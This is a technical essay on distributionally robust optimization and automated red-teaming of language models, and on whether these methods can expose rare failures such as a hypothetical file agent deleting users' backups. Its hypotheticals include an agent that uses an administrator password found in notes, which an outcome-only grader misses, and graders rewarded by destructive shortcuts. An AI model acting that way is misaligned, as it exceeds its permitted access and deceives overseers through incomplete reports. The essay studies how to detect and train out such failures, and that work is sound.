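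Michel and colleagues tested their method on BiasedSST, a set of film reviews that a classifier must label positive or negative. They added "so ," to the start of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones. A classifier can then do well by treating "so ," as a sign of a bad review, but it will fail on the few positive reviews that begin that way. They compared stopping rules on one set of training settings. Selecting a model by average error gave 0% validation accuracy on the worst group. Selecting with saved adversaries raised this to 25%, and adding the KL limit raised it to 31%. Selecting with true group labels gave 51%. Red-teamers could borrow this procedure by testing each new model against every attacker they have trained so far, not just the latest.

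### Learning the weights directly

Parametric DRO needs a generative model that can compute exact probabilities, but the classifier only ever uses the ratio. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, therefore train a network to output that ratio. Any network that maps an example to a score $f_\psi(x)$ will do, including a copy of the classifier. In a batch of $n$ examples, the weight of example $i$ is

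$$\tilde r_i = \frac{e^{f_\psi(x_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{f_\psi(x_j)}},$$

and the two networks play

$$\min_\theta \ \max_\psi \ \sum_i \tilde r_i\, \ell(\theta, x_i) - \tau \sum_i \tilde r_i \log \tilde r_i .$$

With scores of 0, 0, 0 and 2 in a batch of four, the last example gets 71% of the weight and the others just under 10% each. Dividing by the sum stops the adversary from winning by raising every weight at once. The penalty, again with coefficient $\tau$, pulls the weights towards equality. Both networks take gradient steps at the same time.

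Normalizing within a batch takes little compute, but it makes an example's weight depend on which other examples are in its batch. If the adversary upweights 5% of the data, a batch of four contains none of those examples 81% of the time, compared with 4% for a batch of 64. Worst-group accuracy on BiasedSST rose from 37.5% with batches of four to 44.2% with batches of 64. ERM scored 33% in this test but 2% in the main comparison, so settings other than the adversary evidently matter a great deal too.

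The table lists test accuracy for the worst group, followed by average test accuracy. The second dataset, FDCL18, contains 100,000 tweets labelled hateful, abusive, normal or spam. An automatic classifier assigned each tweet to one of four varieties of English, and each group is a combination of a label and a variety.

| Training | BiasedSST | FDCL18 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.2 / 95.1 | 19.6 / 81.6 |
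| Chi-square ball | 4.7 / 95.1 | 15.7 / 81.6 |
| CVaR | 24.4 / 89.0 | 11.2 / 69.2 |
| KL ball | 28.1 / 92.5 | 17.5 / 81.2 |
| Parametric DRO (2021) | 35.0 / 84.2 | 30.3 / 79.9 |
| Learned ratios (2022) | 50.7 / 86.6 | 53.5 / 76.6 |
| Group DRO with group labels | 67.7 / 77.9 | 55.2 / 72.4 |

On the tweets, the learned ratios came within two points of group DRO without using any group labels. The 2021 method was less stable, with a standard deviation of about 10 points between runs on both datasets. On DWMW17, a smaller set of tweets, it raised worst-group accuracy from 53.2% to 69.1% without lowering average accuracy.

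The gains on images were smaller. On CelebA the learned ratios reached 55.8% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 40.3% for ERM and 89.2% for group DRO. On Waterbirds they beat the KL ball by only one point.

Part of parametric DRO's advantage over ERM on tweets may also come from model selection. When Michel and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose among models, ERM's worst-group accuracy on FDCL18 rose from 19.6% to 34.1%, a larger gain than parametric DRO had achieved over ERM without those labels. Parametric DRO still did better when selected the same way, with 47.6%.

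A network can choose better weights than the exact solution for a KL ball because the exact solution depends only on the loss, so it gives high weight to mislabelled examples as readily as to neglected groups. When Michel and colleagues replaced 10% of the labels in BiasedSST with random ones, average accuracy fell by about 20 points for the divergence balls and CVaR, but by only about 5 for the learned ratios. The learned adversary had also picked up a pattern in the classifier's mistakes. Early in training, positive reviews beginning with "so ," made up 26% of the tenth of validation reviews it weighted most, compared with 9% of the tenth with the highest loss.

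All of these scores are classification accuracies. Mislabelling tweets may be unfair if it happens more often to speakers of one dialect, but no classifier in these experiments could produce a harmful reply or action, which is what "safety violation" means here.

### From loss to harm

Red-teaming researchers arrived at nearly the same adversary from the other side. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models*, describe a standard objective for training an attacker. It earns the expected harm of the replies it provokes, minus a penalty for writing prompts that an ordinary language model would find improbable. Paulus and colleagues use an objective of the same kind, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) adds a similar penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the model. If $h(x)$ is the expected harm of the target's reply to prompt $x$, and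 $p$ is the reference distribution, the attacker solves

$$\max_{q} \ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[h(x)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p).$$

This is the penalized problem for the KL ball with harm in place of loss and $\beta$ in place of $\lambda$, so the solution carries over:

$$q^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{h(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\, e^{h(x)/\beta}.$$

An attacker trained to its optimum therefore samples from its reference distribution, exponentially tilted by harm. Paulus and colleagues derive the same formula for their attacker.

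Take the request that makes the file agent delete a user's backups, and suppose that it has a probability of one in a million under the reference. Let $h$ be 1 for that request and 0 for all others. Its share of the attacker's prompts is then

$$\frac{10^{-6}\, e^{1/\beta}}{10^{-6}\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - 10^{-6}} .$$

| $\beta$ | Share of prompts that cause the deletion | KL divergence from the reference (nats) |
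|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.0724 | 50% | 6.2 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 13.8 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential is about 22,000, and 2.2% of the attacker's prompts cause the deletion. Halving $\beta$ squares the exponential to about 485 million, and nearly every prompt causes the deletion. Half the prompts cause it when $\beta = 1/\ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or about 0.0724. Doubling every harm score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the result also depends on how developers set the harm scale.

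The formula also implies that a fully trained attacker would produce varied attacks. If two requests are equally harmful, the exponential multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so if one was nine times as common as the other in the reference, it is still nine times as common among the attacks. *Active Attacks* (2025) argues that red-teaming "is not a pure reward-maximization problem", because the attacker should produce many kinds of harmful prompts.

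### What changes on the way to red-teaming

The shared formula leaves out some large differences. In DRO, the adversary's gain is exactly the model's loss. Paulus and colleagues argue that this is wrong for red-teaming, because an attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish, neither a useful answer nor a proper refusal. They instead reward the attacker for getting the defender to comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, which directs the attacker toward the failures that matter. But the attacker then no longer maximizes the defender's loss, so the defender's average loss on the attacker's prompts isn't its worst-case average loss, and the DRO bound does not follow.

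The reference distribution also changes. In DRO, the divergence ball is centered on real data, so the developer can interpret its radius as a shift in real traffic. Attackers usually start from a language model instead, and the KL penalty mainly keeps their prompts readable. If that language model gives the disk-space request a probability of one in a billion, the attacker with $\beta = 0.05$ sends it 33% of the time instead of 99.8%, even though users send it as often as before.

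Lee and colleagues report three prompts that their classifier scored as almost certain to produce a harmful reply. One was a short request about disrupting a pharmacy, and another was a longer, awkward one about forging credit card rewards. Because the reference model gives long sentences much lower probabilities, their target distribution would generate the pharmacy request more than $10^{24}$ times as often as the forgery request. That ratio does not depend on which request is more dangerous or more common among users.

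The attacker also writes new inputs, which can include requests that no user has ever sent, and this is what advocates of adversarial search want. In parametric DRO, the adversary is a language model that could generate text, but its text never reaches the classifier. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) describes the aim as uniform performance over subpopulations that are already in the training data.

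New inputs come without a correct answer, however, so there is no ordinary loss to compute, and red-teaming needs a judge. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests using a moderation model. Lee and colleagues used a hate speech classifier for older targets and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, for newer ones, and counted a prompt as a success if the score exceeded 0.5. They warn that weighting this score too heavily can lead the attacker to exploit the classifier's errors.

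It also matters whether the judge compares replies or scores them separately. Paulus and colleagues have their judge pick the better of two replies, because they expect language models to compare replies more reliably than they score them. When they switched to separate scores, the rate of harmful replies on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8%, even though the training rewards looked better.

### Attackers that miss the optimum

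The two adversaries are identical only at $q = q^*$, and a trained attacker may not reach that point. This undermines DRO's main intended contribution, an upper bound on harm, because that bound holds only if the inner maximum is exact. The average harm under an attacker that falls short is a *lower* bound on that maximum, and the true worst case may be far higher.

One reason an attacker falls short is that it learns only from the prompts it has tried. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker that wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful behaviours per iteration, for 24 iterations, or 36,864 prompts in all. If such an attacker started from a reference distribution in which the deletion request had a probability of one in a million, it would have a 3.6% chance of ever trying the request, unless success with similar prompts made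 the request more likely. The attacker might therefore never encounter a violation to which the formula assigns 99.8% of prompts.

Training can also collapse onto a single attack. Lee and colleagues used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, to train an attacker against the model Gemma-2b-it. The attacker succeeded with 98.5% of its prompts, but they were nearly identical and caused harmful replies in only one of ten other models. With another algorithm and a bonus for novelty, the attacker never succeeded, even against its own target. A very low temperature could make the tilt narrow, so collapse alone does not prove that an attacker has missed its optimum. But Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to the tendency of most reinforcement learning algorithms to settle on whatever earns the highest reward.

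Their alternative is a GFlowNet, which trains the attacker to match a target distribution. For each prompt, the loss adds a learned constant to the attacker's log-probability, subtracts the log of the prompt's target weight, and squares the result. The loss is zero on every prompt only if the attacker samples prompts in proportion to their target weights. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) continues this work, with attack probabilities proportional to the expected toxicity of the reply.

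Only 11.6% of the GFlowNet's prompts succeeded against Gemma-2b-it. Lee and colleagues then trained the original language model on the most harmful and natural prompts the GFlowNet had found, weighted equally. This raised the success rate to 85.2%, and the prompts also worked on all ten other models, at rates between 23% and 77%. The best attacker in the comparison therefore no longer followed the tilted distribution, because its training gave every selected prompt the same weight.

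Tava measured the variety of attacks during training as the average distance between numerical representations of prompts written for the same behaviour. The attacker kept 49.6% of its original variety after 12 iterations against a fixed defender, and 89.1% against one that trained alongside it. In both cases, the attacker had a KL penalty with a weight of 0.005. The tilt would predict some narrowing, since successful attacks were less varied than attempted ones from the first iteration. Tava could not establish whether training then amplified this difference, and each condition had only one run.

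In DRO, solving the adversary's problem more exactly can make the classifier worse. Michel and colleagues tried this with their 2022 method by letting the adversary take several steps for every classifier step. In a small test problem, worst-domain accuracy fell as the number of adversary steps rose, and it fell further with larger adversaries. When both models were linear and the adversary took 100 steps for each classifier step, training did not converge. The researchers suspect that updating both models simultaneously keeps the adversary from settling on noisy or very hard examples.

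In the 2021 method, too, how far the adversary went seems to have depended more on how fast it learned than on the penalty in the formula. At the penalty's usual temperature of 0.01, an extra 0.05 of loss multiplies an example's weight in the tilt by about 150, so an adversary at its optimum would concentrate on a handful of reviews. Yet changing the temperature a hundredfold moved worst-group validation accuracy on BiasedSST by only 5 points, while making the adversary learn ten times faster or slower lowered it by 16 to 19 points.

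## Can reweighting training data reveal a failure that the data almost never contain?

A DRO adversary can expose a violation that has a one-in-a-million probability only if the training examples include it and the uncertainty set lets the adversary give it noticeable weight. The developer chooses the uncertainty set, but whether the training examples include such a rare violation is mostly luck.

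### How much weight each set allows

Assume at first that the adversary can reweight the true distribution $P$ of requests, and that the loss is 1 for the violation and 0 for everything else. The violation has probability $p$, and the adversary wants to raise it to $q$. Because $f$ is convex, the cheapest way is to multiply the probability of every violating case by $q/p$ and of every other case by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. A divergence ball of radius $\rho$ therefore allows any $q$ with

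$$p\, f\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right) + (1-p)\, f\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right) \le \rho .$$

For the KL ball this becomes

$$q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le \rho,$$

which has to be solved numerically. The chi-square ball and CVaR have explicit limits:

$$q_{\chi^2} = p + \sqrt{\rho\, p(1-p)}, \qquad q_{\mathrm{CVaR}} = \frac{p}{\alpha}.$$

| Uncertainty set | One in a thousand | One in a million | One in a billion |
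|---|---|---|---|
| KL ball, radius 0.5 nats | 13% | 5.1% | 3.1% |
| Chi-square ball, radius 1 | 3.3% | 0.10% | 0.003% |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |

No single column can rank the sets, because their sizes are in different units and a developer could change the order by choosing other sizes. The more informative comparison is along the rows. When the violation becomes a million times rarer, its largest possible weight falls a millionfold under CVaR, about a thousandfold in the chi-square ball and only fourfold in the KL ball. In the family of divergences that Duchi and Namkoong study, the weight falls roughly like $p^{1-1/k}$, so a small $k$ favours rare events. (In their units, a chi-square radius of 1 allows 0.14%.)

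A developer worried about rare violations might therefore choose a KL ball. But the ball needs a radius of 6.2 nats to give the violation half the weight, and a ball that large also allows all the weight to fall on any 0.2% of the requests.

The limits in the table also assume that nothing else has a high loss. Suppose instead that the file agent's loss is 0.10 on ordinary requests, 0.60 on the 2% in Welsh, and 1 on the violation. With a KL radius of 0.5, the worst case gives the Welsh requests 27% of the weight and the violation 0.014%, down from 5.1%. The Welsh requests are 20,000 times as common as the violation, so upweighting them raises the average loss much more for the same divergence. In the chi-square ball, the violation gets 0.0014%. Under CVaR, it still gets 0.01% because it has the highest loss. The KL ball loses most of its advantage over CVaR, and the violation makes up a negligible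 share of the training signal in all three cases.

### Whether the event is in the data

In practice the adversary reweights a sample. The probability that $n$ independent examples include the violation at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If a violation has a probability of one in a million, a training set of 100,000 examples has a 9.5% chance of containing it at least once. In the other 90.5% of training sets, the violation has zero weight, and reweighting cannot change that because a divergence ball contains only reweightings of the sample. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) describes the lack of this restriction as the crucial advantage of a Wasserstein ball.

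If the violation appears in a sample of 100,000, it will usually appear once, which is ten times its true rate. Reweighting within a KL ball of radius 0.5 can then raise its weight to at most 6.4%. Averaged over many training sets, including those without the violation, the maximum weight is about 0.6%, compared with 5.1% for an adversary that could reweight the true distribution.

Duchi and Namkoong's statistical guarantee concerns the true distribution, so it covers violations that the sample missed, but only up to an error term. For the chi-square ball, that term is of the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$ before logarithmic factors and constants, or 0.003 for 100,000 examples. The violation can add at most 0.0014 to the worst-case average loss, so an agent that deletes the backups every time somebody sends the fatal request could still satisfy the guarantee. The same holds for any $k$ between 1 and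 2, because the violation adds at most an amount of the order of $p^{1/k_*}$, which is smaller than the error, of the order of $n^{-1/k_*}$, whenever $n$ is below $1/p$.

A developer might instead want a ball that contains the true distribution with high confidence. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) points out that, unless the true distribution is discrete, an f-divergence ball around a sample can do this only by containing every distribution. Written requests are technically discrete, but most long ones never recur word for word, so even a very large sample omits nearly all of them.

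The amount of data needed to find a violation is inversely proportional to the violation's probability. About three million examples give a 95% chance of including a one-in-a-million request. The company receives a million requests a month, so it could probably find the failure by replaying three months of logs on copies of file systems. But if the logs come from an agent that already had the flaw, about three users will have lost their backups during those months. For a one-in-a-billion request, a 95% chance would require 250 years of logs.

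Training can still change how a model handles an example that has no weight. An agent that has trained harder on other storage requests may also handle the fatal one better. But when Duchi and Namkoong left typewritten digits out of the training set, DRO barely reduced the error on them, although they closely resemble handwritten ones. That result gives little reason to rely on generalization for a failure of a different kind.

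### Rare inputs and rare outputs

So far the violation has come from a rare request that always leads to a deletion. An agent may also delete backups once in every 10,000 times it receives a common request. Uesato and colleagues use a failure probability $f_*(x)$ for each request $x$, which covers both cases because the overall failure rate is the average of $f_*(x)$ over all requests. One request in a million with $f_* = 1$ contributes as much to that rate as storage requests that make up 1% of traffic and have $f_* = 1/10{,}000$.

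A training set of 100,000 examples contains about 1,000 of those storage requests. But in supervised fine-tuning, each request comes with a reference answer, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9999 and the deletion the remaining 0.0001. The loss is then about 0.0001, so low that even an adversary that could reweight the examples without limit would have no reason to choose these. The loss is this low because the data contain the right action and the model nearly always takes it.

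Sampling from the model can expose this failure. If the developers run the agent 30 times on each of the 1,000 storage requests, or 30,000 runs in total, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion. Training methods that score the model's own answers, such as the reinforcement learning in Panaganti and colleagues' experiments, already draw such samples. If a deletion appears in a batch and its loss is high, a DRO adversary can increase its weight. More samples don't help with the one-in-a-million request, because the agent never receives it. Developers need to test new inputs to find a rare request like that one.

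Even when failures appear in the samples, giving them more weight may not teach the model what to do instead. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a maze in which reaching the goal earns 16 points. A short path to the goal runs through a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and demands a payment averaging 32 points. Standard CVaR training runs a batch of episodes and learns only from the worst few per cent. In those episodes the agent met a guard or never reached the goal, so they never include the safe long route, and the agent does not learn it.

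They call this "blindness to success". In their example, a training run uses batches of 400 episodes and learns from the worst 5%, while at least the worst 25% all have the same return. The chance of getting past this point within a million training steps is below one in ten million. Their remedy is to train for average performance first and gradually shift to the worst cases, while a separate sampler learns which conditions are risky and produces more of them. This requires control over the environment, such as choosing the hours when a self-driving car practises. Supervised DRO largely avoids the problem because every example includes a correct answer.

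### Reaching inputs outside the data

Defenders of DRO can reply that a Wasserstein ball includes unseen inputs. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* shows this with a small supply network whose goods pass through three nodes, each of which may fail. The planner chooses how much capacity to build and pays a penalty of 1,000 for each unit that does not arrive. A plan based on the average of past observations needed at least 1,000 observations to come within 5% of the best possible cost, because smaller samples often contained too few failures. A plan based on a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.001 did much better with the same data.

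Such a ball limits how much probability can move to an unseen input. If every observed input lies at least a distance $d$ from the unseen one, moving a probability of $q$ there uses at least $qd$ of the radius $\rho$, so $q$ can be at most $\rho/d$. In the network, where distance is the number of nodes that differ, a sample without any failures allows a probability of at most 0.1% for the failure of one particular node and 0.033% for the failure of all three.

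The advantage also depended on the metric. When the planner treated all states as equally far apart, which turns the ball into a total-variation ball, the plan was no better than one based on the sample average, whatever the radius. The adversary then moves probability to only one new state, in which all three nodes fail and extra capacity is useless. (Total variation counts as an f-divergence under the general definition, and is an exception to the support limit, but here the exception does not help.)

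Nobody has an equally natural metric for the file agent's requests. Counting changed letters places "free up disk space" right beside "free up desk space". A metric based on meaning might place it near "how much disk space is left?", but the reference answer to that question is a number, so moving that training example to "free up disk space" would leave it with the wrong answer. Keeping the moves small avoids this and also keeps the ball close to the data. A radius of 0.1 changed words per request would still allow a weight of 1% on a request ten words away, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about $10^{47}$ ways to replace ten given words, and the adversary would have to search among them for the one that triggers the failure.

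Another way to go beyond the sample is to extrapolate from moderately high losses to extreme ones. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, fit a standard tail distribution to all losses above a threshold $u$. It has a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\xi$, and the estimated average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases is

$$u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1 + \frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right], \qquad s = \frac{P(\ell > u)}{\alpha}.$$

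Suppose 1% of losses exceed 1.0 and $\sigma$ is 0.2. For the worst one in a million cases, the estimate is 3.0 if $\xi$ is close to zero, 4.6 if it is 0.1, and 15.4 if it is 0.3. A sample of 100,000 contains an average of 0.1 such cases, so it cannot be used to check which estimate is right. In simulated hedging of financial contracts, policies trained with this estimate lost less in extreme markets than policies trained on ordinary CVaR, and behaved similarly in normal markets. *Distributionally Robust Optimization as a Scalable Framework to Characterize Extreme Value Distributions* (Kuiper, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) adds a DRO adversary to guard against errors in such a tail model.

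Fitting a tail makes sense in finance, where a huge loss is often a larger version of a small one. But deleting the backups is a different kind of failure from putting a file in the wrong folder, so even a thousand misplaced files contain no information about it. A fitted tail also doesn't provide a request to train on.

Generative adversaries can write new requests, but Michel and colleagues use theirs only to reweight real examples, so training still excludes any request missing from the data. If developers train on the generated requests instead, they will reveal the failure only if the generator writes a request that triggers it. A language model that has read about disk space and backups separately might combine them more often than users do, or less often, and the developers would not know which.

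### The same tilt, with fresh inputs

An experiment with small transformers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) shows what reweighting lacks. Wu and Hilton generated random inputs from eight simple distributions and estimated how often a model would rank a particular token first. The target tokens had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured with 4.3 billion runs per model and distribution. Each estimation method had the equivalent of 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most targets even once.

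One of their methods samples inputs from

$$q(x) \ \propto \ p(x)\, e^{M_t(x)/T},$$

where $M_t(x)$ is the model's score for the target token and $T$ is a temperature. This is the exponential tilt again, with the token's score in place of the loss. A KL adversary tilts a fixed list of examples, whereas this method tilts a distribution from which it can draw new inputs. It starts from one input, uses gradients to propose replacing a single token, accepts or rejects the change, and repeats. Each time the target token comes out on top, the method corrects for the tilt with the weight $p(x)/q(x)$. This method and a simpler search both estimated the probabilities better than plain sampling.

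The search used a score, $M_t(x)$, that can rise before the target token takes first place, so it shows when the search is getting closer. Developers may not have such a signal. A judge that outputs only "deleted" or "not deleted" doesn't provide one. Uesato and colleagues gave the lack of this signal as their reason for not using standard rare-event methods on their simulated humanoid, and learned from weaker agents instead.

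Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that search also often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets, which makes the estimated probability zero. Both they and Wu and Hilton also study estimation methods that don't need a triggering input. One of Wu and Hilton's methods splits the model's internal activations for each of $n$ ordinary inputs into two parts and recombines the parts in all $n^2$ ways, so 65,536 inputs yield 4.3 billion artificial cases. This method assumes that the two parts are independent, which they may not be, and it did worse than search in Wu and Hilton's tests.

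Parulekar and Liu divide the rare event into stages instead. If a tenth of the cases at each stage get through to the next, six stages reach events with a probability of one in a million. Their method also works on activations, and its accuracy depends on how well a fitted distribution describes them. Both approaches can get more information from a sample than reweighting can, but they estimate a failure's probability without producing a request that causes it.

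### An experiment that would settle the matter

A literature search found no experiment that compares DRO, plain sampling and adversarial search on a deliberately planted rare failure. Greenberg and colleagues compare ordinary training, CVaR and active sampling of risky conditions, but the hazard in their test, a guard, appears in one episode out of five. Uesato and colleagues study much rarer failures, and their replay of recorded failures, like reweighting, is limited to cases already in the data. But they did not test a DRO method or retrain the agents on the failures they found.

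A direct test could use the file agent in a sandbox. The experimenters would train it to delete backups in response to a certain kind of request, defined by meaning rather than a fixed phrase. They would set a request generator to produce that kind once in a hundred, 10,000 or a million requests. In a second version, the agent would delete backups at random on a small share of common storage requests. The training data would contain zero, one or ten examples of the failure, along with some mislabelled requests that could also draw weight. The experimenters would then allow the same number of agent runs and judge calls for ERM, each type of DRO, plain sampling from the generator and a learned attacker. Since they know the trigger, they could measure the remaining failure rate on thousands of new triggering requests and check that the agent still does its ordinary work.

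The runs with no examples of the failure would be the most informative. If KL, chi-square and CVaR training reduced the deletions no more than ERM did, the support limit would matter as much in practice as in theory. If these methods reduced the deletions substantially, reweighting related requests would offer some protection against failures nobody has recorded. With ten examples in the data, the comparison would show whether DRO can make as good use of a few known failures as an attacker that can write new ones.

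## Does a high training loss mean a severe harm?

A DRO adversary gives extra weight to the request that leads the file agent to delete backups only if that request is in the training data and has a high loss. The adversary maximizes the loss the developer chose, which usually measures something other than harm.

Suppose destructive requests are common enough to appear in any large sample. The company sorts the agent's requests into four types and scores the harm of each separately from its loss. Botching a job in Welsh or Irish counts as 1, and deleting backups without confirmation counts as 1,000. The mislabelled requests have a wrong reference answer, so the agent gets a high loss for doing the right thing. The last column shows the weights under the exponential tilt at temperature 1.

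| Request type | Share of data | Loss | Harm | Weight under the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.2 | 0 | 61% |
| Badly served language | 4% | 1.5 | 1 | 9.5% |
| Mislabelled | 1% | 4.0 | 0 | 29% |
| Destructive tool call | 0.1% | 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.07% |

Before rescaling, the tilted shares sum to 1.89, so a type gains weight only if its loss exceeds log 1.89, or about 0.63. The weight on the badly served languages more than doubles, as advocates of DRO would want. But the mislabelled requests gain far more, and the destructive call, which causes 96% of the expected harm, loses more than a quarter of its weight. As a result, the expected harm per request is lower under the tilted "worst-case" distribution (0.81) than in the original data (1.04).

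No temperature raises the destructive call's weight noticeably above 0.1%, because its loss of 0.30 is almost the same as the average, 0.29. CVaR at 1% would put all the weight on the mislabelled requests.

### How a catastrophe gets a low loss

A loss of 0.3 for deleting somebody's backups may look contrived, but ordinary training methods can easily produce it. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss of an answer is usually the average over its tokens, the word fragments that a language model generates one at a time. Suppose the reference answer to a storage request has 100 tokens, and one of them decides whether the agent asks for confirmation before deleting. The model gives that token a probability of about one in 22,000, which is a loss of 10, and has a loss of 0.2 on each of the others. The average is

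$$\frac{99 \times 0.2 + 10}{100} \approx 0.30.$$

The other 99 losses stay low because the model predicts each token from the *reference* answer up to that point, so the loss does not include what it would have done after the wrong choice. Adding up the losses instead of averaging them gives 29.8, the same as for a harmless answer of 149 tokens. Scoring shorter spans, as Jin and colleagues do, would dilute the mistake less, but the average over a span of 12 tokens would be about 1.0, still well below the mislabelled requests.

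In reinforcement learning, a flawed grader can assign no loss to a catastrophe. For example, if an agent's job is to free disk space and the grader checks only how much space is free, the agent can get a perfect score by deleting files the user needs. Training then makes the agent more likely to delete such files again, and a DRO adversary moves its weight to jobs with lower scores.

A grader can also check the result correctly but ignore how the agent achieved it. Suppose the agent deletes only temporary files to free the space, using an administrator's password that it found in somebody's notes. The user gets what they asked for, but the agent has committed a violation. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the safety training that OpenAI used for GPT-5, in which the reward depends only on the prompt and the final response. That may be enough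 for a chatbot whose harm lies in its text. But the file agent's final response might say only that 40 gigabytes are now free, and the reward would then miss its use of the password.

*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses part of this gap by scoring a model's reasoning and its final answer separately. This approach could extend to an agent's actions, but the developer would need a judge that recognizes a dangerous action even when the job ends well.

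### When every failure counts the same

Replacing the loss with a judge's verdict, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, is much less useful than it sounds. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that with such a *zero-one loss*, DRO over a divergence ball ranks models exactly as their average failure rates do, except that all models whose worst-case failure rate has reached 100% are tied.

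Like the calculation for rare violations, the proof starts from the fact that the smallest change to the distribution that raises the total probability of failure to a given level multiplies the probability of every failure by the same factor. The model's average failure rate $p$ is therefore the only property of the model that affects the worst-case failure rate $q$.

A second model with a higher average failure rate $p'$ also has a higher worst case. If $p'$ is already at least $q$, the adversary can always raise it a little, which puts the worst case above $q$. If $p'$ is below $q$, the adversary can reach $q$ with factors closer to 1, which takes less than the full radius, and use the rest of the radius to go above $q$.

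For a KL ball with a radius of 0.5 nats, the worst-case failure rate reaches 100% only for models that fail on more than 61% of cases, so only those models tie. Below that threshold, minimizing the worst-case failure rate leads to the same model as minimizing the average failure rate.

Suppose safety training produces two versions of the file agent. One deletes backups on one request in 1,000. The other never deletes anything but moves files to the wrong folder on two requests in 1,000. If the safety rule is "never alter files without confirmation", a binary judge counts both as violations. The worst-case rates are about 13% for the first version and 15% for the second, so DRO selects the version that deletes backups, as would selecting by average rate.

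The theorem assumes that every case the adversary can reweight either fails or doesn't, so it may not apply to agents that behave randomly. Suppose one agent always deletes backups on one particular request in 1,000, and another deletes them on a thousandth of its runs, whatever the request. Both have an average failure rate of 0.1%. But if the adversary can reweight only the requests and not the outcomes, the worst-case rate is 13% for the first agent and 0.1% for the second. In this case, DRO adds information about how failures are spread across requests, but not about how severe they are.

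### Training with a smoother loss

Developers rarely train on a zero-one loss, because it has no useful gradient. They use a *surrogate*, such as the logistic loss, which also depends on how confident the model is. Hu and colleagues show that DRO then amounts to ERM with a loss that rises more steeply where the original loss is high. In the KL case, at a fixed temperature $\lambda$, minimizing the log-sum-exp is the same as minimizing the average of $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, because the logarithm is increasing.

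Let $m$ be a classifier's margin, which is positive when its answer is right and grows with its confidence. The logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. At temperature 1, DRO turns it into $1 + e^{-m}$, the exponential loss, which is known to be sensitive to outliers. A confident mistake with a margin of −4 has a logistic loss of 4.0 and an exponential loss of 55.6.

Hu and colleagues also prove that with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, DRO with common surrogate losses gives the same decisions as the best classifier for the original distribution. They acknowledge that these assumptions are strong. With limited data and simpler models, DRO can change the classifier a great deal, as it did on Duchi and Namkoong's typewritten digits. Hu and colleagues' result suggests that steepening the loss does not always improve the decisions.

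Their remedy is to let the adversary change only the shares of categories that the developer has named, as in group DRO, and to limit how far those shares can move. For a chi-square ball of moderate radius $\delta$, the worst-case failure rate is again the average plus $\sqrt{\delta}$ times a standard deviation, now taken over the categories' failure rates. Two models with the same average can therefore have different worst-case rates. With two equally common categories and $\delta = 0.5$, a model that fails on 10% of each has a worst-case rate of 10%, while a model that fails on 0% of one and 20% of the other has a rate of 17%.

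Hu and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on eight datasets, letting the shares of the classes shift within a KL radius of 0.5. On a letter-recognition task, training against the restricted adversary lowered the worst-case error from 36.6% under ERM to 22.5%, but raised the average error from 14.3% to 19.3%. On census data, the worst-case error fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the average error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. On satellite images there was no gain. Training against the unrestricted adversary gave a higher average error than ERM on all eight datasets and a higher worst-case error on five of them.

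Grouping examples into categories stops the adversary from concentrating on a few odd examples, but the adversary still ranks the categories by failure rate or loss. If the four types in the table were the categories, the destructive calls would still rank third, behind the mislabelled requests and the badly served languages.

### Outliers and catastrophes

Experiments have shown a problem similar to the 29% weight on mislabelled requests. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. On the original 5,049 training records, both CVaR and chi-square DRO were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training.

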